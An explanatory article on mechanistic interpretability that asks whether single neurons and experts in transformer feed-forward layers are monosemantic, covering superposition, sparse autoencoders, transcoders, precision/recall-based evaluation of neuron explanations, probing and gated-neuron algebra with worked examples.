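# Whether single neurons and experts in transformer feed-forward layers act as monosemantic units

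## Neurons, experts and learned features

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It turns each token of a text (a word or part of a word) into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between token positions. Feed-forward layers, also called MLPs, process each position separately. They hold two thirds of a transformer's parameters, according to *Mixture of A Million Experts* (He, 2024).

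To explain how a transformer produces its output, researchers have to break its feed-forward layers into parts small enough to describe. The obvious candidates are the layers' neurons and, in many recent models, their experts. A unit is called monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. For some years most researchers took neurons to be polysemantic and trained separate networks to find more monosemantic units, usually called learned features. In 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*) and Shabalin and Piotrowski (*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*) both found neurons more useful for explaining models than the field had assumed.

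### The feed-forward layer as a sum over neurons

A transformer carries a vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's initial embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. For this reason, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024), following earlier work, describes layers that "read from" and "write to" the stream.

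A feed-forward layer takes the vector x, expands it into a wider list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function σ to each number, and projects the list back down to the size of the stream. With bias terms left out, the whole operation is a sum:

y = Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ, where aᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x)

Each term is one neuron. The vector kᵢ is its read direction, and the dot product kᵢ · x measures how far the input points in that direction. The nonlinearity, commonly a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, turns that number into the activation aᵢ. The vector vᵢ is the write direction, and the neuron adds vᵢ, scaled by aᵢ, to the residual stream. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) popularized this view of the layer, with kᵢ as a "key" that matches certain inputs and vᵢ as the "value" that a match retrieves. The hidden list is typically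 four times as long as the residual stream, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), so a model with a stream of 4,096 numbers would have 16,384 neurons in each feed-forward layer.

Most current models use a gated version, which *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) brought into the transformer. The output is still a sum of activations times write vectors, but two weight matrices now produce the activations:

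a = σ(W_gate x) · (W_up x)

The dot means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, so neuron i multiplies a gate value by a content value. In the SwiGLU variant, σ is the Swish function, a smooth relative of the ReLU. The PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families adopted this variant, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026). Gating makes it harder to assign each neuron a single read direction, because two rows of weights now determine when the neuron is active. It also lets activations go strongly negative, because the content value can have either sign. When the content value is negative and the gate is open, the neuron subtracts its write vector from the stream.

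### Routers and experts

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many, and runs only a few of them on each token:

y = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

Here Eᵢ is an expert and gᵢ(x) is the weight that the router gives it. The router is a small learned component that scores the experts against x, keeps the k with the highest scores and sets the weight of every other expert to zero. This design saves computation by letting a model hold far more parameters than it uses on any one token.

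An ordinary expert is itself a feed-forward network with hundreds or thousands of neurons. The standard mixture that He used as a baseline had 128 experts, each as large as the whole feed-forward layer of the corresponding ordinary ("dense") model. Writing each expert as a sum over its neurons gives y = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vᵢⱼ, so one can still examine either a single neuron inside an expert or the expert as a whole.

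He also built the opposite extreme, a layer called PEER in which every expert has exactly one neuron:

eᵢ(x) = σ(uᵢ · x) vᵢ

This is the ungated neuron described earlier, with a router in front of it. It is usually called a rank-one expert because, without the nonlinearity, it would be a matrix of rank one, which can only produce multiples of vᵢ. The layer held 1,048,576 such experts and each token used 128 of them, so the router in effect assembled a small feed-forward network for each token from a shared pool. He replaced the middle feed-forward layer of otherwise ordinary language models with this one and compared the best model of each type at the larger of two training budgets. Perplexity on held-out web text (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 16.45 with one-neuron experts, 17.12 with ordinary experts and 18.31 with the dense layer.

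| Native unit | What it adds to the output | What decides whether it contributes | Directions it can write along |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron in a dense layer | aᵢ vᵢ | its own activation | one |
| One-neuron expert | gᵢ σ(uᵢ · x) vᵢ | the router, then its own activation | one |
| Ordinary expert | gᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vᵢⱼ | the router, then the activation of each neuron in it | up to as many as it has neurons |

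The router makes a one-neuron expert less self-contained than the formula suggests. Only the few highest-scoring experts run for each token, so whether one runs depends on the others' scores. To avoid comparing every token with a million routing vectors, Xu Owen He builds each expert's routing vector from two halves, taken from two lists of 1,024. Each half therefore serves 1,024 experts, and training cannot change when one expert runs without also affecting when the experts that share either half with it run.

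### Why the neuron coordinates are special

Any vector can be written in many coordinate systems, most of which carry no information about how a model works. Rotating every vector in the residual stream, and building the reverse rotation into the weights of every layer that reads it, leaves the model's outputs exactly the same. Each coordinate of the stream now holds a different mixture of the old ones, so there is no reason to expect coordinate 17, for example, to mean anything. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such a coordinate system non-privileged.

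The hidden activations in a feed-forward layer have what Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis, with the individual neurons as its axes, because the activation function σ acts on each number separately. For example, if two neurons have inputs (1, −1), a ReLU turns them into (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1) instead. Mixing neurons before the activation function and undoing the mixing afterwards therefore alters the model, although reordering them does not. The same reasoning extends to experts, since the router's top-k selection acts on one score per expert.

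The layer's output y has no privileged basis. It is added to the residual stream with no elementwise function in between, so its coordinates are as arbitrary as the stream's. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons between "neurons" and learned features often used these output coordinates as the neurons. They measured how much this matters on a subject-verb agreement task in Llama 3.1 8B. For each kind of unit, they looked for a small set, called a circuit, that keeps the model choosing the right verb form when every other unit of that kind is frozen at its average value. Circuits of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. Arora and colleagues hypothesize that the neuron activations' privileged basis explains the gap, which fits the algebra well.

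A privileged basis makes it sensible to ask what a neuron means, but training may still leave concepts spread across many neurons. Elhage and colleagues observed that cleanly interpretable neurons seemed rare in large language models.

### Superposition

Their explanation was superposition: a network can store more concepts than it has dimensions, by giving the concepts directions that overlap. The smallest instructive case has three concepts in two coordinates, with their directions spread at 120 degrees:

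w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2), w₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

If the concepts are present with strengths f₁, f₂ and f₃, none of them negative, the stored vector is

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ = (f₁ − ½f₂ − ½f₃, (√3/2)(f₂ − f₃))

The first coordinate depends on all three concepts and the second on two of them. No other choice of axes gives a coordinate that depends on only one concept. The other two concepts' directions would both have to be perpendicular to that coordinate's axis, so they would lie along a single line, which is impossible because they are 120 degrees apart.

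*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the concepts can still be recovered in this arrangement by taking the dot product of h with each of the three directions and applying a ReLU. If only the first concept is present, with strength t, the dot products are t, −½t and −½t, and the ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero, leaving the correct values t, 0 and 0. The method gives wrong values when concepts occur together. If the first two are both present at strength t, it returns ½t for each instead of t. If all three are present equally, the directions cancel and h is zero, as it is for an input containing none of them, so no method could distinguish the two cases.

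How much error this causes depends on how often the concepts occur together. If each of the three appears independently on one input in a hundred, then about one percent of the inputs that contain any of them contain more than one. The network is slightly less accurate on those inputs, but it gains a third concept on all the rest. Elhage and colleagues found triangles of this kind, among other arrangements, when they trained small networks to compress and restore artificial data. They consider the equilateral triangle the best layout for three equally important, equally rare concepts.

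The argument against monosemantic neurons rests on three premises. First, the world contains far more concepts worth representing than a layer has neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, lists this among the assumptions of the toy model. Second, most concepts are absent from most inputs, so they rarely interfere with one another. Third, the network can tolerate the interference that remains. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the last two as the conditions under which more concepts than dimensions can be represented reliably. If all three premises hold, a network trained to reduce its error should represent more concepts than a layer has neurons, and its neurons should end up responding to several each.

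That conclusion is only a tendency. Counting alone shows very little, because if 1,001 concepts must share 1,000 neurons, one neuron could carry two of them and the other 999 could carry one each. The premises also hold better for some concepts than for others. Depending on a concept's rarity and its importance to the task, the toy networks ignored it, stored it in superposition, or gave it its own dimension. The triangle comes from a network with a linear hidden layer, so Elhage and colleagues also trained a version with a ReLU on that layer, which gave it true neurons. This version had ten concepts and five neurons. Monosemantic neurons dominated when concepts were common, polysemantic ones took over as concepts grew rarer, and in between the same network had both. Elhage and colleagues regard this network as a weak guide to real models because the hidden ReLU isn't useful for its task.

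Exceptions also occur in language models. Shi and colleagues describe earlier work on the Pythia models that found single neurons in the middle layers that detect French text or program code. Removing one French neuron raised the prediction error by 8 percent in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2 percent in one with 6.9 billion. Even a neuron that detects a concept cleanly can therefore have little effect on the model's predictions.

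Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Two concepts may have orthogonal directions that lie at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, so both neurons respond to both concepts even though the directions do not overlap. Polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with more than enough neurons, when random initial weights start two concepts off on the same neuron and training never separates them. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained model. The distinction matters in practice because adding neurons to a layer should reduce overlap caused by a shortage of them, but might not reduce accidental mixing. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) starts from the related hypothesis that sparse routing eases the pressure towards superposition in mixture-of-experts models.

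### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If concepts sit in superposition, one way forward is to look for their directions directly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers fit to a finished model. It takes a vector h from some chosen point in the model, expands it into a much longer list z, and rebuilds h from that list:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises the sum of the entries of z, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Later designs enforce sparsity in other ways, such as keeping only the k largest entries. Each entry of z is a learned feature. A row of W_enc determines when the feature is active, and a column of W_dec gives the direction it contributes to the rebuilt vector.

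A transcoder has the same form, but it takes the input x of a feed-forward layer and tries to predict that layer's output:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

A transcoder learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, with the training loss ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁. This differs from an SAE's loss only in the target, since an SAE reconstructs the vector it receives. An SAE therefore describes what the model represents at one point, while a transcoder offers a substitute for the layer's computation. Neither matches its target exactly, and the remaining error is an unsolved problem for both.

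Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders in place of feed-forward layers because those layers make it hard to trace how features affect one another. The influence of one SAE feature on another across a feed-forward layer passes through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and changes with the input. The direct influence of one transcoder feature on another in a later layer is the product of two factors. The first is the earlier feature's activation, which depends on the input. The second is the dot product of the earlier feature's write direction and the later feature's read direction, which is fixed by the weights. The same method helps describe what a feature responds to. For one transcoder feature in the first layer of the small model GPT-2, they computed how strongly each token in the vocabulary would directly activate it. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk",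 "chenko" and "kowski", and they concluded that the feature responds mainly to Polish surnames.

Apart from its output bias, a transcoder is an ungated feed-forward layer, only wider and sparser. Its output is a sum of activations times write vectors, just like the sum over neurons, so a learned feature and a native neuron are the same kind of object and can be compared vector by vector. However, the neuron is part of the original model, while the learned feature comes from a second training run, in which researchers choose the transcoder's width. One dictionary fitted to Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, though only about 12 million of them were ever active. Shi and colleagues prefer the neutral word "latents" for these units because a study has to establish whether they correspond to concepts the model itself uses.

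### Reading, writing and keeping one role

Saying that a neuron or an expert does one describable job involves three claims, and some can be true of a unit while others are false.

An ungated neuron depends on its input x only through kᵢ · x, so it has a single read direction. The open question is whether inputs with a large kᵢ · x have anything in common that a person could name. Gated neurons and one-neuron experts depend on an additional weight vector, and an ordinary expert has no single read direction.

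Monosemanticity can also concern what a unit writes. A neuron can only add multiples of its output vector vᵢ, but that vector may not have a describable effect, such as making a family of related words more likely. A gated neuron can also have a negative activation, which pushes the output in the opposite direction. An ordinary expert with 500 neurons can write anywhere in a space of up to 500 dimensions.

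A monosemantic unit should also play the same role wherever it is active. A neuron might detect the size of a number in equations and do something unrelated in prose. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested part of this by giving three Llama models the same arithmetic problems as symbols, as Python code and as word problems. They identified the neurons that mattered most in each format and found a small set common to all three. They then took problems that a model solved in one format but failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. For addition and subtraction, this corrected more than 97 percent of the failures, which is good evidence that these neurons, as a group, play the same role in all three formats. Every prompt was arithmetic, however, so the experiment doesn't show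 what the same neurons do in text that contains no arithmetic.

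## What it means for a unit to carry one concept

To test whether a unit responds to one concept, researchers need a precise criterion. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, supply one. A neuron a fits a description E if, for every input q in a test set,

a(q) > 0 if and only if q belongs to E.

"If and only if" combines two claims. The unit has to fire only on the concept, and it has to fire on every occurrence of the concept. Precision measures how far the unit meets the "only" claim, and recall measures how far it meets the "every" claim:

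precision = P(concept present | unit fires)

recall = P(unit fires | concept present)

Huang and colleagues swap the two names because they treat the description as a prediction of the neuron's activity. All figures in this section use the definitions above.

A monosemantic unit should also stay precise when it activates weakly. It must have one effect on the rest of the model too, but neither measure covers this because both concern only the inputs on which the unit fires.

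The word "fires" also needs a definition. A ReLU neuron outputs exactly zero on many inputs, but a gated neuron almost never does, so researchers have to choose a cutoff. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend keeping about the 64 largest activations in a layer on each token and treating the rest as off. Raising the cutoff can only lower recall and usually raises precision, so either score is hard to interpret without knowing the cutoff.

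### A worked example

Suppose a unit fires on 1,000 tokens of a corpus. Of these, 300 concern a concept X, including 95 of the 100 tokens on which the unit is most active. In the whole corpus, 2,000 tokens concern X.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision in the top 100 | 95 / 100 | 95% |
| Precision over the full range | 300 / 1,000 | 30% |
| Precision outside the top 100 | 205 / 900 | 23% |
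| Recall | 300 / 2,000 | 15% |

Seventy percent of this unit's activations concern something other than X, and it does not activate on 1,700 of the 2,000 occurrences of X, but someone who read only the top 100 examples would call it an X unit. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 2 × 0.30 × 0.15 / (0.30 + 0.15) = 0.20, where 1 would be perfect.

The unit still carries a lot of information about X. If the corpus has a million tokens, X occurs on 0.2 percent of them but on 30 percent of those where the unit fires, 150 times the base rate. Later layers could use this information in combination with other units. A unit can therefore be far from monosemantic and still matter to how the model handles X.

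Plain accuracy is useless for a concept this rare. The unit's activity matches the presence or absence of X on 99.76 percent of the million tokens, but a unit that never fired would match on 99.8 percent.

### Reading the strongest examples

The simplest way to find out what a unit responds to is to collect the inputs that activate it most and look for something they share. At best, this measures precision among those inputs. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that the method can be wrong even about them.

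"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" examined single coordinates of the language model BERT's final-layer output on 624,712 sentences from four datasets. The Quora questions that most activated coordinate 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences began with dates and reported historical events, while the top sentences from novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags. Each dataset on its own suggested one clear meaning, but the meanings were unrelated. Across the four datasets, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per coordinate.

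Random directions looked as meaningful as single coordinates. Two annotators agreed on a pattern in 82 percent of the sets of top sentences for random directions, 80 percent of those for single coordinates, and 14 percent of sets of random sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed the illusion to three causes. First, the datasets occupy separate regions of BERT's vector space, so the most extreme sentences in a given direction differ from one dataset to the next. Second, similar sentences lie close together within a region, so the top ten tend to resemble one another whatever the direction encodes. Third, annotators sometimes saw patterns where others saw none.

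These coordinates belong to a vector like the residual stream and are not feed-forward neurons. The axes of such a vector have no privileged status, so it is unsurprising that random directions did as well as the coordinates. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether neurons are monosemantic, though it gives strong evidence that top examples from one dataset are not enough to determine this.

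Real feed-forward neurons can be misleading in the same way. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), the study that found the French neuron in the Pythia models, also describes an early neuron in the smallest Pythia model that fired on "prime factors" and on many unrelated phrases. Of its 20 strongest activations over 10 billion tokens of text, 16 were on fragments of German words beginning with "Schönhe", so those 20 examples leave out nearly everything else the neuron responds to.

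### Written descriptions and their scores

A model can have hundreds of thousands of neurons, too many for people to read the examples for each one. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 instead. GPT-4 received excerpts marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short description of the neuron. It then predicted the neuron's activation on each token from the description alone, a step known as simulation. The description's score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. The team published descriptions for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL.

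Huang and colleagues audited the best of these descriptions, drawing 300 neurons at random from the 0.6 percent with a score of at least 0.8. For each neuron, they tested whether it fired on words that fitted its description in generated sentences, and whether the description fitted text from a large corpus that activated the neuron. The neurons fired on 64 percent of the words that fitted (recall), and only 50 percent of the text that activated them fitted (precision). A neuron described as responding to days of the week fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Among these 300 neurons, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with the F1 score from the audit, so it did not help identify which of the top descriptions were accurate.

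The original score used only ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random, and Huang and colleagues show how such a small sample can hide a bad description. For example, a neuron might fire only on "2000" while its description reads "years 2000 and 2001". The description is wrong about every "2001", but the score drops only if at least one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 percent.

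Later methods run the test with less computation. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes two, both from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024). In detection, a judge model uses a description of the unit to predict whether the unit fires anywhere in a new excerpt. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the unit fires on one highlighted token.

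Suppose a perfect judge applies fuzzing to the unit from the worked example, with the description "X" and equal numbers of activating and silent tokens. If the activating tokens come from the top 100, the judge is right on 95 percent of them and on nearly all the silent ones, so overall accuracy is about 97 percent. If they come from the full range, accuracy drops to about 65 percent. Neither version would show the unit's low recall, because X occurs on only 1,700 of the 999,000 silent tokens and a random sample of 100 silent tokens would usually contain no X.

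The test therefore depends heavily on the examples where the feature does not fire. EleutherAI, a research group, describes a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". "The word 'stop'" is too broad a description of this feature, but random text would rarely expose the error because little of it contains "stop". The test must include sentences in which "stop" follows some other word.

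In 2025, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, put the scores themselves to the test. They took units with a known matching concept and made the concept wrong in two ways. Deleting half of its labels at random imitated a description that is too narrow, and adding random labels until there were twice as many imitated one that is too broad. A reliable score should fall both times. Only five of 18 scores did so for more than 90 percent of units in every version of the test: F1, the overlap of activations and labels divided by their union, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve. (This cosine similarity compares a unit's activations with the labels across many inputs. It is a different quantity from the cosine between two units' weight vectors.)

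Judging a unit only by its top examples never penalised an overly broad description. A neuron that fires only on pets gets a perfect score for "animal", since every pet is an animal. Correlation did penalise such descriptions when the inputs were sampled uniformly. When half the inputs came from the top of the activation range, as in the method of Bills and colleagues, it did so for only 60 percent of units. This explains much of the gap between the 2023 scores and the audit.

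Even if the scoring is sound, a description may score poorly because the unit is polysemantic, because the model that wrote the description missed the unit's one concept, or because that concept has no short name.

### Tests without a description

Paulo and Belrose count a unit as interpretable if a person can look at examples and tell which other texts would activate it, even if its meaning doesn't fit into a sentence. Several tests use this criterion.

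The interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic introduced the sort evaluation in *Circuits Updates* (2024). A judge model receives top-activating excerpts for two units, plus one further excerpt that activates one of them, and has to decide which unit it activates. Random guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time. In their version, Shabalin and Piotrowski used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, gave it ten excerpts of up to 40 tokens for each unit, and ran 500 trials per configuration.

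A high score shows that something sets a unit's examples apart from another unit's, but those examples may still cover more than one concept. Suppose unit A fires on recipes and tax law, while unit B fires on football. If A's ten excerpts include both of its topics, the judge will correctly assign a new excerpt about tax law to A, even though A is polysemantic. The test is harder when A and B have related meanings, but random pairs seldom do. Sort evaluations also don't measure recall, because every excerpt activates one of the two units.

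Anthropic built a companion test, the contrastive evaluation, after noticing that a "flower" feature might fire on a description of one flower but not another. Claude writes two nearly identical sentences, only one of which involves a given concept, such as photosynthesis. The researchers find a feature that fires on just one of the sentences, and a judge tries to predict which one from the feature's top examples. If the feature ignores half the cases its examples suggest, the judge will often be wrong. Anthropic warns that both tests measure only one notion of interpretability.

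Paulo and Belrose's own test, intruder detection, is stricter about mixed meanings. The judge receives five excerpts, four that activate the unit and one that doesn't, and has to find the odd one out. Guessing is correct 20 percent of the time. Suppose a unit has two unrelated meanings, each responsible for half of its activations. All four activating excerpts then share a meaning in only one trial in eight. In half of the trials they split three to one, so two excerpts look like the intruder.

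The four activating excerpts always come from the same tenth of the unit's activation range, so the test yields separate scores for weak and strong activations. Paulo and Belrose tried it on 56 features from sparse autoencoders fitted to a small language model, SmolLM2. People found the intruder 65 percent of the time on average, and 78 percent at the strongest activations. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores for the features correlated with the human scores at 0.85, so a language model can replace human judges reasonably well. A much smaller text-embedding model scored close to chance at most activation strengths, and its scores correlated with the human ones at only 0.48.

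In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) compare a unit's activations on texts about one concept with its activations on texts about another, without using a judge. They measure the difference with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical and largest when they do not overlap. The comparison uses the whole activation range. But perfect separation does not show that a unit has one meaning, since a unit that always fired at strength 2 on French and at strength 5 on German would separate the two perfectly while responding to both. The method also cannot detect a response to any concept missing from the labelled data.

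### k-sparse probing

Probing starts from a concept and looks for units, the reverse of all these tests except the last. Researchers label tokens by whether the concept is present, record the model's activations, and train a simple classifier to predict the labels from those activations. In k-sparse probing, the classifier may use only k neurons.

Checking every possible set of k neurons is impractical for all but small k, so most studies rank the neurons one at a time. *The Expert Strikes Back* uses a common rule, which gives neuron j the score

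sⱼ = | E[hⱼ | concept present] − E[hⱼ | concept absent] |

Here hⱼ is the neuron's activation and E is its average over the labelled tokens. The k neurons with the highest scores are the inputs to a logistic regression. If the classifier works well with k = 1, one neuron is enough to detect the concept in the labelled data. If it works well only with many neurons, the model may store the concept in superposition, or the concept may be a combination of simpler ones that have their own neurons.

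The rule is flawed because it ignores how much each neuron's activation varies. A noisy neuron that averages 10 with the concept and 7 without it scores 3. A neuron whose activation is always 2 with the concept and always 0 without it scores only 2, although it is a perfect detector. Gurnee and colleagues proposed two alternatives. One trains a series of probes and discards the neurons with the smallest coefficients at each step. The other solves the selection problem exactly, which is feasible only for small k.

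A more serious problem is that success at k = 1 shows only that a neuron distinguishes the positive examples from the negative ones the researchers chose. *The Expert Strikes Back* treats such success as a sign of a monosemantic neuron, and its datasets contain equal numbers of tokens with and without the concept. For the unit in the worked example, a balanced sample of 2,000 tokens with X and 2,000 without would contain 300 correct activations and, on average, 1.4 false ones. Precision would be 99.5 percent instead of 30 percent, because the balanced sample leaves out nearly all of the unit's other activations. Recall would still be 15 percent, so the F1 score would remain low, but a unit with high recall would have a nearly perfect F1 score.

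Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, but paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations by raw count. The rest were section titles.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found a starker mismatch in Gemma 3 4B. They probed its first six layers for 1,500 two-word phrases such as "social security", using negative examples that contained only one of the two words. In each layer, the best single neurons ranked a positive and a negative example correctly 85 to 89 percent of the time on average. But in a large sample of web text, the best neuron for each phrase never had its strongest activation on that phrase. The neurons helped detect the phrases but were not dedicated to them. Probing is therefore a good way to find candidates, but a probing result needs a second check on ordinary text before it counts as evidence of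 monosemanticity.

### Hard cases

The negative activations of gated neurons complicate the definition. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that strong activations of the two signs are about equally common and that different input directions produce them. Suppose a neuron is strongly positive on French text and strongly negative on program code. By the plain definition it is polysemantic, because it responds to two unrelated concepts. However, it writes in opposite directions in the two cases, so later layers can distinguish them. If both concepts produced positive activations, the neuron would write in the same direction for each, and later layers could tell them apart only by using other units. It therefore makes sense to follow Shabalin and Piotrowski and count each sign as a separate unit. Positive and negative activations should then be ranked separately, since a list ordered by absolute value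 would mix the two kinds of example.

A clean top range with a mixed middle, as in the worked example, is common in real models. When Shabalin and Piotrowski ran their sort evaluation on a neuron's ten strongest excerpts, neurons did about as well as transcoder features. When they instead drew one excerpt from each tenth of the activation range, the neurons' scores fell noticeably. Learned features can have the same problem. The best-known feature in Anthropic's dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet is named after the Golden Gate Bridge. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, points out that the name fits only at very high activations, which the author roughly estimates from a graph to be less than 10 percent of the total.

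One response is to claim only that the unit means X above a certain strength. Whether that is good enough depends on how much the unit adds to the stream below that strength. Suppose the unit in the worked example has an activation of 10 on each of its top 100 tokens and 1 on each of the other 900. The weak activations then supply 900 of a total of 1,900, or 47 percent of what the unit adds to the stream. Weighting each token by its activation gives a precision of (95 × 10 + 205 × 1) / 1,900, or 61 percent, which is a fairer summary than the 95 percent for the top 100 tokens or the 30 percent for all 1,000.

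A unit's meaning at low activation may differ from its meaning at high activation and still be related to it, because the unit may track something that comes in degrees. Paulo and Belrose examined this by changing their intruder test so that all five excerpts activated the same feature, but the intruder came from a different tenth of the activation range. If a feature only marked a concept as present or absent, the excerpts would look alike and the judge, Llama 3.1 70B, would do no better than chance. If the feature tracked a matter of degree, the judge should find a weak example among strong ones about as easily as a strong example among weak ones. With one of the weakest examples among four of the strongest, the judge found the intruder 51 percent of the time. In the reverse arrangement, accuracy dropped to about 13 percent, which is below chance, so neither account fits most of these features.

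Some concepts also divide into finer ones. Whether the title neuron is monosemantic depends on whether paper titles and section titles count as one concept or two. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to respond to athletes in particular sports, but the average activation on each token showed that most of them responded to the sport in general. They also suggest that a small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters, where a larger model has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. If any concept is allowed, every unit counts as monosemantic, because a unit that responds to X and Y can be described as responding to the single concept "X or Y". Oikarinen and colleagues rightly allow such compound concepts in their framework for measuring whether a description is accurate. But a claim that a unit is monosemantic also requires a concept that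 people would recognise as one thing without looking at the unit first.

Precision and recall help to show how broad a unit's concept is. Low precision with high recall suggests that the concept is broader than the label, although a polysemantic unit gives the same result. High precision with low recall suggests a narrower concept. Gurnee and colleagues probed for verbs in general and found a neuron that fires on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones. A unit's concept need not match any human category. The French neuron also fires on French names in English text, and many of the neurons for program code don't fire inside code comments. Gurnee and colleagues consider these neurons monosemantic but extremely hard to prove so. Proving it for the French neuron would require an exact definition of French and a search through billions of tokens for rare exceptions.

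The remaining difficulty is that a unit can have a clear trigger but an unclear effect. In its summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI acknowledges that the method explains a neuron's behaviour only in terms of the input text, and mentions a neuron that activates on periods. Knowing this trigger does not tell us what the neuron is for. Gurnee and colleagues looked at neurons that fire on the punctuation at the end of a sentence and multiplied their write directions by the matrix that turns the final vector into a score for each possible next token. Most capitalised words became more likely, especially ones like "Finally" and "However", and most lower-case words became less likely, which fits the start of a new sentence. But a few lower-case words, such as "amazon" and "wordpress", also became much more likely, which suggests that the neurons have a second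 purpose, helping to write web addresses.

This calculation covers only a neuron's direct effect on the output, but many neurons act through later layers. Huang and colleagues captured both kinds of effect by changing activations inside GPT-2 XL. In one of their examples, the model is given "The year after 2023 is", but one neuron's activation is set to the value it would have if the year were 2000. If that neuron alone carried the year, the model would answer 2001. On most tasks, changing the neurons whose GPT-4 descriptions best matched the concept had about as much effect as changing random ones. Changing neurons whose measured activations tracked the concept had a much larger effect, but only when hundreds were changed together. No single neuron changed the answer in any task, so none of those tested controlled it alone. A neuron could still consistently push the model in one direction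 without changing the answer, but detecting that requires a finer measure.

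## What a single neuron reads and writes

Every neuron has exactly one write direction by construction, even if it responds to a dozen unrelated things, so having one is not evidence of monosemanticity. Whether a person can describe that direction is a separate question. An ungated neuron also has a single read direction, but a gated neuron has two read vectors, and how they combine depends on how active the neuron is.

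### The read directions of a gated neuron

Take one gated neuron with read vectors w_gate and w_up and write vector v. Its gate value is g = w_gate · x, its content value is u = w_up · x, and its activation is a = σ(g)u. When g is large and positive, the usual choices for σ (Swish and the similar GELU) return almost exactly g, so the activation is close to the product gu. Simple algebra splits this product into two squares:

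gu = ¼[(w_gate + w_up) · x]² − ¼[(w_gate − w_up) · x]²

A strongly positive activation needs an input with a large component along w_gate + w_up and a small one along w_gate − w_up. A strongly negative activation needs the opposite.

Shabalin and Piotrowski reach the same result using the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to x raises the activation fastest. When the gate is open, the gradient is approximately u·w_gate + g·w_up. It points along w_up + w_gate if u is close to g, and along w_up − w_gate if u is close to −g. They treat these as the neuron's effective read directions, one for each sign of the activation. In the negative case, moving an input along w_up − w_gate raises the activation towards zero, so the inputs that make it strongly negative lie in the opposite direction, w_gate − w_up.

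A neuron with w_gate = (1, 0), w_up = (0, 1) and the Swish function shows the effect. All the inputs below have the same length, about 5.7.

| Input x | Gate value g | Content value u | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 15.7 |
| (4, −4) | 4 | −4 | −15.7 |
| (5.7, 0) | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 5.7) | 0 | 5.7 | 0 |
| (−4, −4) | −4 | −4 | 0.3 |
| (−4, 4) | −4 | 4 | −0.3 |

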